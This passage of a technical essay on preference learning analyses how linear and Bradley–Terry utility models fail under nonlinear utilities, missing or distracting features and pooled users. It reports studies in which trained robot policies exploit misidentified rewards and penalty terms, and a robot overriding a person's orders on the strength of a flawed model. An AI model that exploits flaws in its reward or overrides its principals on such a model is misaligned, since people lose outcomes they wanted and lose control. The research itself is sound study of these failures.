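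A weighted sum can do very badly when features interact strongly. For example, a user values a chatbot's answer by the worse of its accuracy $x_1$ and clarity $x_2$, so her utility is $\min(x_1,x_2)$. The chatbot can give four answers, with features (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 0). The third is worth 0.45 to her and the others are worth nothing.

A linear model never selects the balanced answer unless both its weights are zero. The balanced answer's features are an average of the other three answers' features, with shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, so it lies inside their convex hull, the triangle they form. Its score is therefore the same average of their scores, which cannot exceed the highest of the three and equals it only if all three are the same. Since (0, 0) always scores zero, that requires both weights to be zero. With any other weights, this user loses 0.45, all the utility available,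 however many questions she answers.

The failure depends partly on which answers are available. If the chatbot could also give every answer on the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), equal weights would select the one at about (0.71, 0.71), her favourite. Weighted sums can select the best trade-off when the edge of the available set bulges outward, but can miss it when the edge bends inward.

### The utility of an average and the average utility

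Suppose the chatbot tosses a coin between the accurate but unreadable answer and the clear but false one. The average features are (0.5, 0.5), better than the balanced answer on both counts, so any linear model with positive weights prefers the coin toss. The user gets a useless answer every time:

$$U\big(\mathbb{E}[x]\big)=\min(0.5,\,0.5)=0.5,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[U(x)\big]=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 0=0.$$

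Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which deals with tasks that have several rewards, use "scalarised expected return" for the utility of the average outcome and "expected scalarised return" for the average utility of the outcomes. The two are equal when the utility is linear.

Which of them matters depends on the situation. A workshop that sells bolts and nuts in pairs can make 1,000 bolts a day, 1,000 nuts a day, or 450 of each because changing the machine over takes time. If it alternates between bolt days and nut days, it averages 500 pairs a day, so the mixture is better than the balanced option. This works because the workshop can store one day's bolts until it makes the nuts. A patient who will have only one operation to relieve pain and restore movement can't combine the results of several, and should take the option that does a fair amount of both.

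A linear model is unreliable even for the workshop. Equal weights give the same score to making only bolts, making only nuts and alternating between them, so the program could return any of the three. With unequal weights, it returns a policy of making only one of the two.

A nonlinear utility also complicates planning. When the utility is a sum over time, a robot can choose its next step without tracking what it has already collected. If the user's utility is instead the smaller of two totals, the best next step depends on which total is currently smaller, so the policy needs that information as input.

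Comparisons of finished outcomes give information about the utility of single outcomes, which is the right quantity for the patient and the chatbot user. The loss occurs later, when the program replaces each outcome with its features, averages the features and scores the average.

### What the fit learns instead

Logistic regression returns weights even when no weights describe the user's preferences. With unlimited answers, it converges to the pseudo-true weights $w^\dagger$, which minimize the average KL divergence that Pukdee and colleagues derived for Bradley–Terry fits, with each score restricted to a weighted sum of the features. The econometrician Halbert White gave general conditions for this kind of convergence in 1982. Maximizing the average log-likelihood of an answer minimizes the KL divergence because the log-likelihood equals minus the entropy of the user's answers minus the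 divergence, and the entropy does not depend on $w$.

Suppose the same chatbot user compares all six pairs of answers equally often, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with her true utility. The pseudo-true weights on accuracy and clarity are then about 0.11 each. The two worthless answers with one good quality each score 0.11, and the balanced answer scores 0.10. The fitted model therefore ranks the balanced answer third out of four, although she prefers it to each of the others.

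The mix of questions shifted the coffee robot's weights in the previous section, and with a nonlinear utility it can even reverse their sign. A single feature is enough to show this. A cook wants her refrigerator at 5 °C, the dial runs from 0 to 10, and her utility at temperature $x$ is $-(x-5)^2$. The linear model has one weight, and scores a temperature as $wx$. For two temperatures $a$ and $b$,

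$$U(a)-U(b)=(a-b)(10-a-b),$$

while the model's difference is $w(a-b)$. The weight that reproduces her answers to this pair is therefore $10-a-b$. A comparison of 1 and 3 degrees calls for a weight of 6, and a comparison of 7 and 9 calls for −6. The fitted weight has to lie between the smallest and the largest of the weights that the different pairs call for.

If every comparison is between temperatures below 5, the weight is positive and the program turns the dial to 10. If every comparison is between temperatures above 5, the weight is negative and the dial goes to 0. Both settings have a utility of −25, the lowest on the dial, so the regret is 25. When the questions cover the whole range symmetrically, the two halves cancel and the weight is zero. The model then predicts the same utility for every setting, and choosing one at random gives an average regret of 8.3, a third of the regret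 in the other two cases.

Held-out comparisons from the same range would not reveal the problem. Below 5 degrees, warmer is always better, so a model with a positive weight picks the temperature she prefers in every pair. If the questions come evenly from 0 to 8 degrees, the model still ranks 72% of pairs correctly and still chooses 10. The problem comes from applying the weight outside the range in which she answered. If the dial only went from 0 to 5, the same weight would choose 5, her favourite.

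With several features, the pseudo-true weights have a similar meaning. When differences in utility are small, the divergence for a pair is approximately one eighth of the squared gap between the true utility difference and the model's. The fit then becomes a least-squares problem. If the two options are independent draws from one distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, its solution is

$$w^\dagger\approx\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\,U(\phi)\big),$$

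and for Gaussian features this equals $\mathbb{E}[\nabla U(\phi)]$, the average slope of the true utility over the options shown. For the refrigerator it is $10-2m$, where $m$ is the average temperature in the questions. So a linear fit to a nonlinear utility is best read as a summary of the user's trade-offs in the region she was asked about.

### Why wrong linear models often predict well

The refrigerator is hard for a linear model because warmer is better below 5 degrees and worse above it. For many other features, more is always better or always worse, and psychologists have long known that weighted sums do well with them. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that predicted outcomes such as students' grades from a few measurements. He called a linear model proper if a statistical procedure had optimized its weights, and improper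 if the weights came from elsewhere, such as an expert's intuition or a decision to make them all equal.

In one of his examples, the formula for the true value has no linear term. In a 1961 experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and greyness. The true value was $ij+jk+ik$, where $i$, $j$ and $k$ were the positions on the three scales, and people saw it after each attempt. Their estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, while an equally weighted sum of the three features correlated 0.97.

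To explain the figure, suppose each scale runs in equal steps from 1 to 7 and the three vary independently. The best weighted sum then accounts for 16/17 of the variance of $ij+jk+ik$, a correlation of 0.97. If the scales instead run from −3 to 3, the same formula has zero correlation with every weighted sum. On positive scales, increasing any feature always raises the value, and a weighted sum captures most of this effect. On scales centred at zero, increasing size raises the value when the sum of the other two features is positive and lowers it when that sum is negative.

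Linear approximations are favoured by what Dawes calls conditional monotonicity, where designers can scale each feature so that a higher value predicts a higher outcome, whatever the values of the other features. He thought people were good at choosing and coding features this way but bad at combining them. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, add that noise also favours linear approximations.

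The exact weights matter less than one would expect. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five problems, the ellipses and four real prediction problems, fixing only the signs. The average random model did about as well as linear models of expert judges, and equal weights did better. At the University of Oregon, an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of a student's college correlated 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave to 111 graduate students. The predictions of a regression fitted to half the students correlated 0.38 with the ratings of the other half.

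According to Dawes, fitted weights beat equal weights on new data only with about 15 to 20 observations per feature. The coffee robot's four features would therefore require 60 to 80 observations, but each participant answered ten questions. The comparison is rough because a numerical rating is more informative than a choice between two videos, while actively chosen questions are more informative than random ones. Equal weighting requires knowing in advance whether each feature raises or lowers utility.

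The scale of a feature can determine whether a linear model succeeds. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to judge from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. 77% of the officers predicted better than linear models of their own judgments, which seemed to contradict the usual finding that such models outperform the people they are based on. Lewis Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were highly skewed. After he transformed them to look more normal and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers.

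Linear models can also reproduce the choices of some people who refuse to make trade-offs. Such a person might compare two options on the most important feature, look at the second feature only if they tie on the first, and so on. With three yes-or-no features, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce all her choices, because each weight is larger than the sum of those after it. With continuous features, no finite weights can do this, because she would take the slightest gain on the first feature over any gain on the second.

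Someone who compares options one feature at a time, starting with the most important, would make almost the same choices as someone who makes trade-offs. Hogarth and Karelaia count 28 pairs among the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no features. In 19 of them, one option is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one, so any sensible rule gives the same choice. In the other nine, the person who goes feature by feature disagrees only once with someone whose top feature counts for less than the other two together.

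The results are similar with more options. When the true utility is linear over yes-or-no features, *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* finds that elimination by aspects, which goes through the features in order and discards the options that lack each one, is highly effective over a range of conditions. For continuous features, Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, find that sensible rules disagree in 8% to 30% of the cases examined. Their analysis assumes that the best prediction is linear in the features, so it measures how well simpler rules approximate a weighted sum and doesn't test linear models on arbitrary utilities.

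Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, had people choose apartments from sets of different sizes. They fitted a compensatory model, in which a strength on one feature can make up for a weakness on another, as in a weighted sum. They also used records of the participants' reasoning to see how they decided. As the set size changed, participants used different attributes and the fitted parameters shifted as the researchers had predicted. The researchers had also expected the model to predict choices less accurately, but found no support for this.

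Pseudo-true weights would produce that combination. They fit the chooser's choices in a given setting, so they predict well there, but they may not apply in another.

Good predictions don't fully justify using a linear model to learn a policy. Critics told Dawes that correlations ignore how serious mistakes are. He replied that most social decisions require picking the best from a set, and that correlations reflect rankings well. His reply is fair for a university, which admits the top applicants from an existing pool, but not for the refrigerator program, which turns the dial to 10 after being given only comparisons of colder settings.

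### When the options trade one feature against another

Dawes writes that his finding that weights hardly matter seems to hold generally, as long as the features are not negatively correlated. In his example, one person gives $Y$ twice the weight of $X$, and another does the reverse. If the features are uncorrelated, the two people's scores still have a correlation of 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.93 when the features have a correlation of 0.5, and zero when it is −0.8.

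A wrong functional form is also easier to detect when the features are negatively correlated. Suppose the earlier user, who values the smaller of two features, has options drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution in which both features have the same mean and variance. By symmetry, the linear fit gives the features equal weights. Her utility is the average of the two features minus half the gap between them, and the linear model captures only the average. An exact calculation gives the following results.

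| Correlation between the features | Correlation of the linear score with her utility | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 83% |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 75% |
| −0.9 | 0.36 | 63% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |

The user and the model are the same in every row. As the features become more opposed, the options differ less in their average and more in their balance, which the model misses.

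In *When Choice Models Fail* (1989), Eric Johnson, Robert Meyer and Sanjoy Ghose examined choices between Pareto-optimal products. A product is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good on every attribute and better on one, so if one product in such a set is better than another on some attribute, it is worse on a different one. Marketing researchers often fit choice models to questionnaires in which product attributes vary independently. In computer simulations, a compensatory model fitted to such data was a poor guide to the compensatory model that described choices between Pareto-optimal products.

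Research on simple decision rules has reached similar conclusions. *Regions of rationality* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) finds that sensible rules mostly make similar choices when attributes have moderate to high correlations, but that the choice of rule can matter when the correlations are low. It also describes a simulation by Barbara Fasolo, Gary McClelland and Peter Todd with 21 options and six attributes. When the correlations were positive, it made little difference whether the attributes had equal or unequal weights. When they were negative, the success of equal weighting depended on how many attributes it included.

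Preference learning tends to create the unfavourable case. If everyone agrees that more distance from the laptop is better and a more upright cup is better, the robot learns little from a question in which one motion is better on both. The useful questions make the user give up some of one for more of the other. The policy search then discards motions that are worse on every feature, so the final choice is among motions that trade the features against each other.

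Dawes mentions a case where this worked well. When the Denver police were choosing a new bullet, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had experts rate the candidates on stopping power and risk of injury, then weighted the two equally. The chosen bullet did better than the old one on both. Only eight bullets were Pareto-optimal, and Dawes points out that any weighting rule would have chosen one of them. But some Pareto-optimal options are not chosen by any weighting rule, such as the chatbot's balanced answer among its four options.

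### Whether people's judgments are additive

How often these failures occur depends on how far real users' utilities are from additive, and the evidence on this is mixed. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) reviewed research on how consumers decide which products to consider seriously, and found that noncompensatory models did better in some cases but not others.

People also struggle to apply a weighted sum even when they want to. Hogarth and Karelaia note that people have difficulty doing so with more than about three pieces of information and turn to shortcuts, and that they find trade-offs hard both emotionally and intellectually. So a weighted sum that predicts someone's answers is only weak evidence that she computes one.

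The opposite mistake is also possible, because a person with additive tastes can give answers that look as if her tastes interact. Louviere and Meyer (2012), in *Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices*, describe an experiment in which people learned to predict the strength of copper alloys from unfamiliar attributes. They became good at it and seemed to have learned a formula, but those who thought aloud gave no sign of using one. They compared each new alloy with similar ones whose strength they already knew.

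Louviere and Meyer then simulate a consumer who judges in this way. She values a new product $i$ at

$$EV_i=\delta\,V_z+(1-\delta)\,p,$$

where $V_z$ is the value of the most similar product she has tried, $\delta$ is how similar it is and $p$ is her default guess. Products have two attributes with six levels each, and their true value is the sum of the two levels. If she has tried the worst product and the best, her judgments of all 36 look roughly additive. If she has tried only three in the middle of the range, they show an interaction among the products least like the ones she knows.

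The interaction comes from her inexperience and would fade as she tried more products, but a flexible utility model fitted to her early answers would represent it as a lasting preference. The same could happen with a participant who has only seen a robot arm move at medium distance. An interaction in the data is therefore not always a reason to replace the linear model.

Philosophers disagree about whether value is additive. *The Significance of Value Additivity* defines value as additive if the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming this, and argued that it is false for some wholes, which he called "organic unities". For example, a knife and fork are very useful together, but either alone is much less useful.

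The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the additive view, which he says seems unpopular in both ethics and economics. He assumes that some things are valuable in themselves and others only for what they lead to. This suggests a reply to the knife and fork example. The knife and fork are valuable only because they let someone eat a meal, so a list of features that includes the meal doesn't need to include them. When features interact, then, the list may contain the causes of what the user wants instead of the thing itself. For example, the coffee user's concern with tilt near the laptop might reduce to a single feature, the chance of spilling coffee on it.

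Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) criticizes a common way of arguing about which factors matter morally. In what he calls a contrast argument, a philosopher compares two cases that differ in only one factor and, if they seem equally good or bad, concludes that the factor never matters morally. This follows only if each factor makes the same contribution whatever else is present and the contributions add up. Otherwise, a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may still matter in another.

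Designers of comparisons can make the same mistake. Suppose a robot shows the coffee user two motions that keep the cup well away from the laptop and differ only in tilt. She has no preference between them, so the linear model learns a weight of zero on tilt. To discover that she cares about tilt, the robot also has to vary it close to the laptop.

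## When features the user cares about are missing

A robot that measures tilt but has learned to ignore it can correct the mistake by asking about tilt near the laptop. Without a tilt measurement, it has to fit every answer using the features it does have. The effect on those features' weights depends on whether they varied together with tilt in the questions.

### What the remaining weights absorb

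Write $x$ for the differences in the measured features between two options, as before, and $z$ for the difference in the missing one. The user answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with index $v=w^\top x+\gamma z$, and the robot fits a logistic regression on $x$ alone. If all the differences are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, $z$ splits into a part that follows the measured features and a remainder $e$ that is independent of them:

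$$z=c^\top x+e,\qquad c=\Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z),\qquad v=(w+\gamma c)^\top x+\gamma e,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of $x$. The remainder has nothing to do with anything the robot sees, so it only makes the answers noisier. Averaged over $e$, the chance that the user picks $A$ depends on $x$ only through $(w+\gamma c)^\top x$, and slope consistency applies. With unlimited answers, the fitted weights are

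$$\beta=\lambda\,(w+\gamma c),\qquad \lambda\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)/3.29}}.$$

The number 3.29 is $\pi^2/3$, the variance of the logistic noise that the Bradley–Terry model implicitly adds to the index.

If the missing feature is independent of the measured ones, $c$ is zero and the fitted weights are $\lambda w$, so they are all too small by the same factor but their ratios are correct. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, credits Yatchew and Griliches (1985) with first deriving this shrinkage. In his simulations, one measured feature, one missing feature and the noise contribute equally to the index, so by the formula the fitted weight should be about 0.70 of its true value. The average over 100 simulated data sets of 3,000 answers each was 0.664. Cramer attributes the extra shrinkage to the shape of the noise,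 which is no longer logistic once it includes the missing feature. When the missing feature could take only two values, the average fell to 0.606.

Omitting a feature distorted the predictions much less than the weights. Raising the measured feature by one unit changed the average probability of a "yes" by 0.129, whether or not the model included the other feature. Only one feature remains in these simulations, so we cannot use them to test whether the ratios between the remaining weights stay the same. For that we have to rely on the theorem and its Gaussian assumption.

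As with a wrong response curve, the change of scale matters under a KL penalty but not for ranking known outcomes. It also makes users hard to compare, because a user whose answers depend on many features the robot does not measure will seem to care less about all the features it does measure.

The robot can still have regret even when the ratios are correct. If two independent Gaussian features matter equally to the user, but the robot judges many motions by only one of them, the motion it picks improves on a typical one by, on average, 71% ($1/\sqrt2$) as much as the best motion would.

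When the missing feature is correlated with a measured one, the measured one takes over part of its weight. Let $x$ be speed and $z$ smoothness. The user wants her coffee quickly but cares more about avoiding jolts, so her true utility is $x+2z$, and the robot measures only speed. In the motions it shows her, the faster ones are jerkier. Both differences have variance 1, and their correlation is −0.8. Then

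$$x+2z=x+2(-0.8x+e)=(1-1.6)\,x+2e=-0.6x+2e.$$

The fitted slope is negative because $1-1.6<0$, and it is about −0.5 after shrinkage. The policy therefore slows the arm down, even though she prefers a faster arm at any given smoothness.

For motions like those in the questions, slowing down is right, because one unit less speed comes with 0.8 units more smoothness on average, a net utility gain of 0.6. But suppose an engineer installs a controller that is equally smooth at every speed, so the robot can set $x$ anywhere from −3 to 3 without affecting $z$. It chooses −3, but she would have chosen 3, so the regret is 6. The robot could not have predicted this from her earlier answers, because they reflect only how smoothness varied with speed in the motions she was asked about.

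Testing the model on held-out comparisons of the old motions doesn't reveal the problem either. Leaving aside the noise in her answers, the model picks the motion she prefers in 65% of pairs, which is the best any model can do with speed alone. If the correlation were −0.95, it would be right 81% of the time, and at −0.99, 91%. The slope before shrinkage would also get closer to −1, the opposite of the weight she gives to speed. So a stronger correlation makes the model more accurate on the old motions but worse for a policy that breaks the correlation.

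### When obeying beats learning

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied missing features in a game where a robot can follow a person's orders or act on what it has learned from them. Each round offers ten actions, and each action has ten features, all independent and Gaussian. The person's utility $U$ is a weighted sum of the features. She orders one action, with a probability proportional to $e^{U/2}$, so she often misses the best one. The robot fits weights to all the orders so far by maximum likelihood and then takes the action with the highest score, whether or not she ordered it. The researchers measure its "autonomy advantage", the average utility it gains over simply obeying:

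$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[U(\text{robot's action})-U(\text{ordered action})\big].$$

When the robot's model has the right features, its advantage over obeying approaches the maximum as the user gives more orders, because the robot learns the user's weights and stops repeating the user's mistakes. If some features are missing, the robot disobeys more often than it should, and the advantage can be negative, in which case the robot would do better to obey.

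Irrelevant extra features had milder effects. They made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but the advantage still converged to the maximum because the model can learn to give the extra features zero weight. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is far better than including too few, and they propose a way for the robot to detect missing features.

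The Gaussian derivation helps to explain the loss. Because the features are independent, leaving some out should not change the ratios among the remaining weights, and a similar symmetry argument applies to choices among ten actions. The robot does worse than it would by obeying because it acts without seeing the missing features, while the person's order, though noisy, reflects all ten features. By a rough calculation with the same settings, a robot that learns from unlimited orders must still see about half of the features to match obedience.

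### Features that should not matter

Extra features did much more harm in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), which studied simulated robot tasks that included reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch. A program compared pairs of robot motions using each task's true reward. A small neural network learned from up to 52,326 of these comparisons, and a policy was then trained on the network's scores.

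At first the researchers gave the networks every feature that the true reward depends on, along with others. On new comparisons, the networks picked the better motion 97% of the time in the reaching task and 98% in the feeding task. But the resulting policies reached the target in only 10% of attempts and fed the patient in 60%, compared with 83% and 99% for policies trained on the true reward. The networks scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the policy search did not cause the failures.

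The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward does not depend on how fast the joints turn, but joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning took it far beyond anything in that data. Tien and colleagues use the term "distractors" for features like joint speed. Performance in the reaching task fell almost linearly with the number of distractors in the input, and removing all of them improved it drastically. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data did not work, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty term as well.

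Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature there does matter. The network received the spoon's position relative to the mouth as a signed number. In most training motions the spoon approached from the front, where moving it further forward is an improvement, so the network also gave higher reward for moving it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The refrigerator dial went to 10 for the same reason, because the training comparisons covered temperatures below 5, where higher was better.

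Hiding relevant features was even worse. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network received all the relevant features, and 4.0% when it received no information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same features hidden still succeeded 99.0% of the time. The 97.3% is far above the 60% in the main experiment, so success also depends on other details of the training.

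The policy therefore did not need information about the food, but the reward network did. The simulator computes the true reward from everything that happens, so spilling lowers the policy's reward even when its inputs leave out the food, and the policy learns motions that keep the food on the spoon. A reward network without information about the food cannot penalise a spill. Instead it put more weight on the distance to the mouth, and on one joint angle and two motor commands that have no bearing on the true reward. This is the same absorption as in the speed example, but in a network.

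Both studies find that missing features do harm, but they reach different conclusions about extra features, and their set-ups explain much of the difference. In the obedience game, the person's utility lies within the robot's linear model, the extra features are independent of everything she cares about, and later rounds offer the same kinds of actions as earlier ones. Correlated extra features would only slow the learning down. If an irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.95 with a relevant one, the robot needs about ten times as many answers to learn their weights as precisely as it would if they were uncorrelated. Tien and colleagues used a fixed set of comparisons and a network flexible enough to fit them in many ways. Their policy search then reached states outside the data, where reward functions that match on the data can differ completely.

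Noise also did more damage than the Gaussian derivation suggests. When the simulated users answered with Bradley–Terry noise, which mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed high but the policies became much worse. In the scratching task, the network failed even with all the relevant measurements, no distractors and perfect answers. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a feature recording whether the robot had just scratched. The network could have computed this feature from the measurements it already had, but it had not learned to combine them.

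These are results from 2017 and 2022, with small models and simulated people, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems.

### The person as a missing feature

When a company pools answers from many people, the model's inputs usually do not include who gave each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the learned utility. Hidden context can be the person's identity, the instructions she received, or information available to her but not to the system.

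Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Suppose that 80% of its users come from high-income families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. As an invented example, suppose a reply about the grant has a utility 1 lower than a reply with essay tips for these users, and 10 higher for the other 20%. The grant reply is better on average, by $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$, but users prefer it in only 20% of comparisons. The fitted model therefore gives it the lower score, and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant.

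No algorithm could fix this using the same answers. If the grant reply were worth only 3 more to low-income students, the average difference would be $0.2\times3-0.8\times1=-0.2$ and the essay tips would be the better reply, yet every student would answer as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. In their model, each person always picks the option she prefers, so her answers don't show how strongly she prefers it.

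With more than two replies, the fitted scores follow the Borda count, a long-established voting rule. The Borda count of a reply is the average probability that it beats another:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of replies, $p(a,b)$ is the share of answers that favour $a$ over $b$, and a reply ties with itself. The result holds when every pair appears equally often and each reply $a$ has its own score $r(a)$, free of any features. At the maximum of the likelihood, predicted wins equal actual wins for every reply:

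$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b}p(a,b).$$

The left side increases with $r(a)$, so a reply with more wins must have a higher score.

The Borda count can disagree with majority rule. The college example shows this if we add four replies about other kinds of financial aid. High-income students like the essay tips best, then the grant, then the other aid. Low-income students like the grant best, then the other aid, then the essay tips. Leaving out comparisons of a reply with itself, the essay tips beat each of the other five replies 80% of the time, for a total of 4.0. The grant beats the essay tips 20% of the time and the other four replies always, for a total of 4.2. Adding the four replies therefore makes the model score the grant highest instead of the essay tips, although 80% of students still prefer the essay tips and nobody has changed their mind.

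This also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. If the high-income students claimed to like the grant reply least, its total would fall to 1.0 and the essay tips would win again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit still ranks replies by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every reply, except for some unusual noise distributions. This case resembles the independent missing feature. The grant reply doesn't meet this condition because the students' situation has a large effect on its value and much less on the value of the others.

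The instructions given to annotators affected the reward models trained on a public data set from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful chatbot response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above a safe one in 52.4% of cases, the model trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary requests, though, the harmlessness model did no better than chance, picking the more helpful response only 49.5% of the time.

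So far we have assumed that the kind of person a user is has no connection with the questions she answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's expertise may affect both the prompts she writes and the responses she prefers. Expertise then behaves like a correlated missing feature. If experts want terse answers and ask most of the programming questions, the model learns that answers about programming should be terse, and a beginner who asks a programming question gets a reply meant for experts.

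### Preferences that everyone shares

If everyone prefers one reply to another, a model that can score each reply independently will at least give the preferred reply the higher score. Economists call this property Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear model can violate it. In their setting, each person's utility is itself a weighted sum of known features, so the only missing information is who is answering.

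This example adapts theirs, with a simplification from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Two thirds of users have weights (1, 4), one third have (−1, 0), and everyone compares all pairs of four replies without making mistakes. The Bradley–Terry fit gives weights of about (0.34, 0.19).

| Reply | Features | Utility for two thirds | Utility for one third | Fitted score |
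|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Every user prefers D to C, but the model scores C higher. The weights depend on all the other pairs, about which users disagree. Large weights would produce confident predictions for those pairs, so the fitted weights are small. C and D are so close together that small weights give them nearly equal probabilities of being preferred, and getting their order wrong barely worsens the fit.

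Choosing C over D lowers each user's utility by only 0.01, but the same weights can cause larger losses with other replies. A reply with features (−2, 1) would be worth 2 more than C to every user, but the model scores it 0.48 lower.

Ge and colleagues prove that the failure can occur with a wide class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry one. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that one set of weights in the proof is wrong, but that the theorem holds once it is corrected. Hollender and Kraiczy treat the users as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people, and the learned reward can then favour a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. They also show that the failure can occur with just one consistent user if the designer limits the size of the weights, because comparisons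 between distant options then determine how the limited weight is allocated.

More flexible models can still violate unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. Ge and colleagues replace loss minimization with a voting rule. The rule gives priority to replies that win more majority contests, but considers only rankings that respect unanimity and that some weighted sum can produce. Nasipuri and colleagues let each reply's score deviate from the weighted sum during fitting, with a penalty for deviating, and then keep only the weighted sum. On a data set with individual annotators' answers, their method violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

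Choosing the comparisons differently can also restore unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for linear models when the differences between paired options all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. A short calculation shows why. By symmetry, the answers of user $i$ pull the fit straight towards her own weights $w_i$, and the length of $w_i$ makes no difference because she always picks the option she prefers. If $\alpha_i$ is her share of the answers, the fitted weights are therefore proportional to

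$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,\frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|}.$$

If every user prefers D to C, D also scores higher on this average. But D can still score higher when most users prefer C, and a user who cares ten times as much as everyone else about every feature has no more influence than anyone else. The low-income students would have the same problem here as with the grant.

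## How an error in the utility becomes an error in the policy

The same fitted weights can lower users' utility by 0.01 on one pair of replies and by 2 on another. The loss depends on which outcomes the policy search can reach and how large the model's errors are on those outcomes. One guarantee covers every kind of error discussed so far, but it requires the learned utility to be accurate everywhere.

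### What accuracy everywhere guarantees

Let $\hat U$ be the learned utility after the best rescaling, meaning multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of an offset, neither of which changes the best policy. Suppose $\hat U$ is then within $\epsilon$ of the true utility $U^*$ on every outcome. Write $J^*(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected true and learned utility, $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\hat\pi$ for the one that maximizes $\hat J$. Then

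$$J^*(\pi^*)\;\le\;\hat J(\pi^*)+\epsilon\;\le\;\hat J(\hat\pi)+\epsilon\;\le\;J^*(\hat\pi)+2\epsilon.$$

The first and last steps hold because $\hat U$ is accurate to within $\epsilon$, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher learned score than $\hat\pi$. Regret is therefore at most $2\epsilon$. No smaller bound holds in general, because if two outcomes are worth $2\epsilon$ and 0 and the model scores both at $\epsilon$, the program may choose the worse one, which gives a regret of exactly $2\epsilon$.

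For a robot that earns a reward at every step and discounts the future by $\gamma$, errors of up to $\epsilon$ per step add up to at most $\epsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so regret is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a closely related result, that changing the reward by at most $\epsilon$ changes the best attainable value by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 per step can reduce the total discounted reward by up to 2, out of a possible 100. A constant offset in every step's reward is harmless only if all policies run for the same number of steps. If the robot can finish early, a positive offset rewards it for taking longer.

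A sharper bound holds when the true utility is linear. With $\mu^*$ and $\hat\mu$ for the average features of the best policy and the chosen one, $w$ for the true weights and $\hat w$ for the learned ones,

$$\text{regret}=w^\top(\mu^*-\hat\mu)\;\le\;(w-\hat w)^\top(\mu^*-\hat\mu)\;\le\;\|w-\hat w\|\,\|\mu^*-\hat\mu\|.$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat w^\top(\mu^*-\hat\mu)$ cannot be positive. This bound lets us apply results on reward learning to the policy. Zolnouri and Cayci, for example, bound the error in the weights and leave policy optimization to future work. An error in the weights reduces the policy's utility only slightly when the two policies have similar features.

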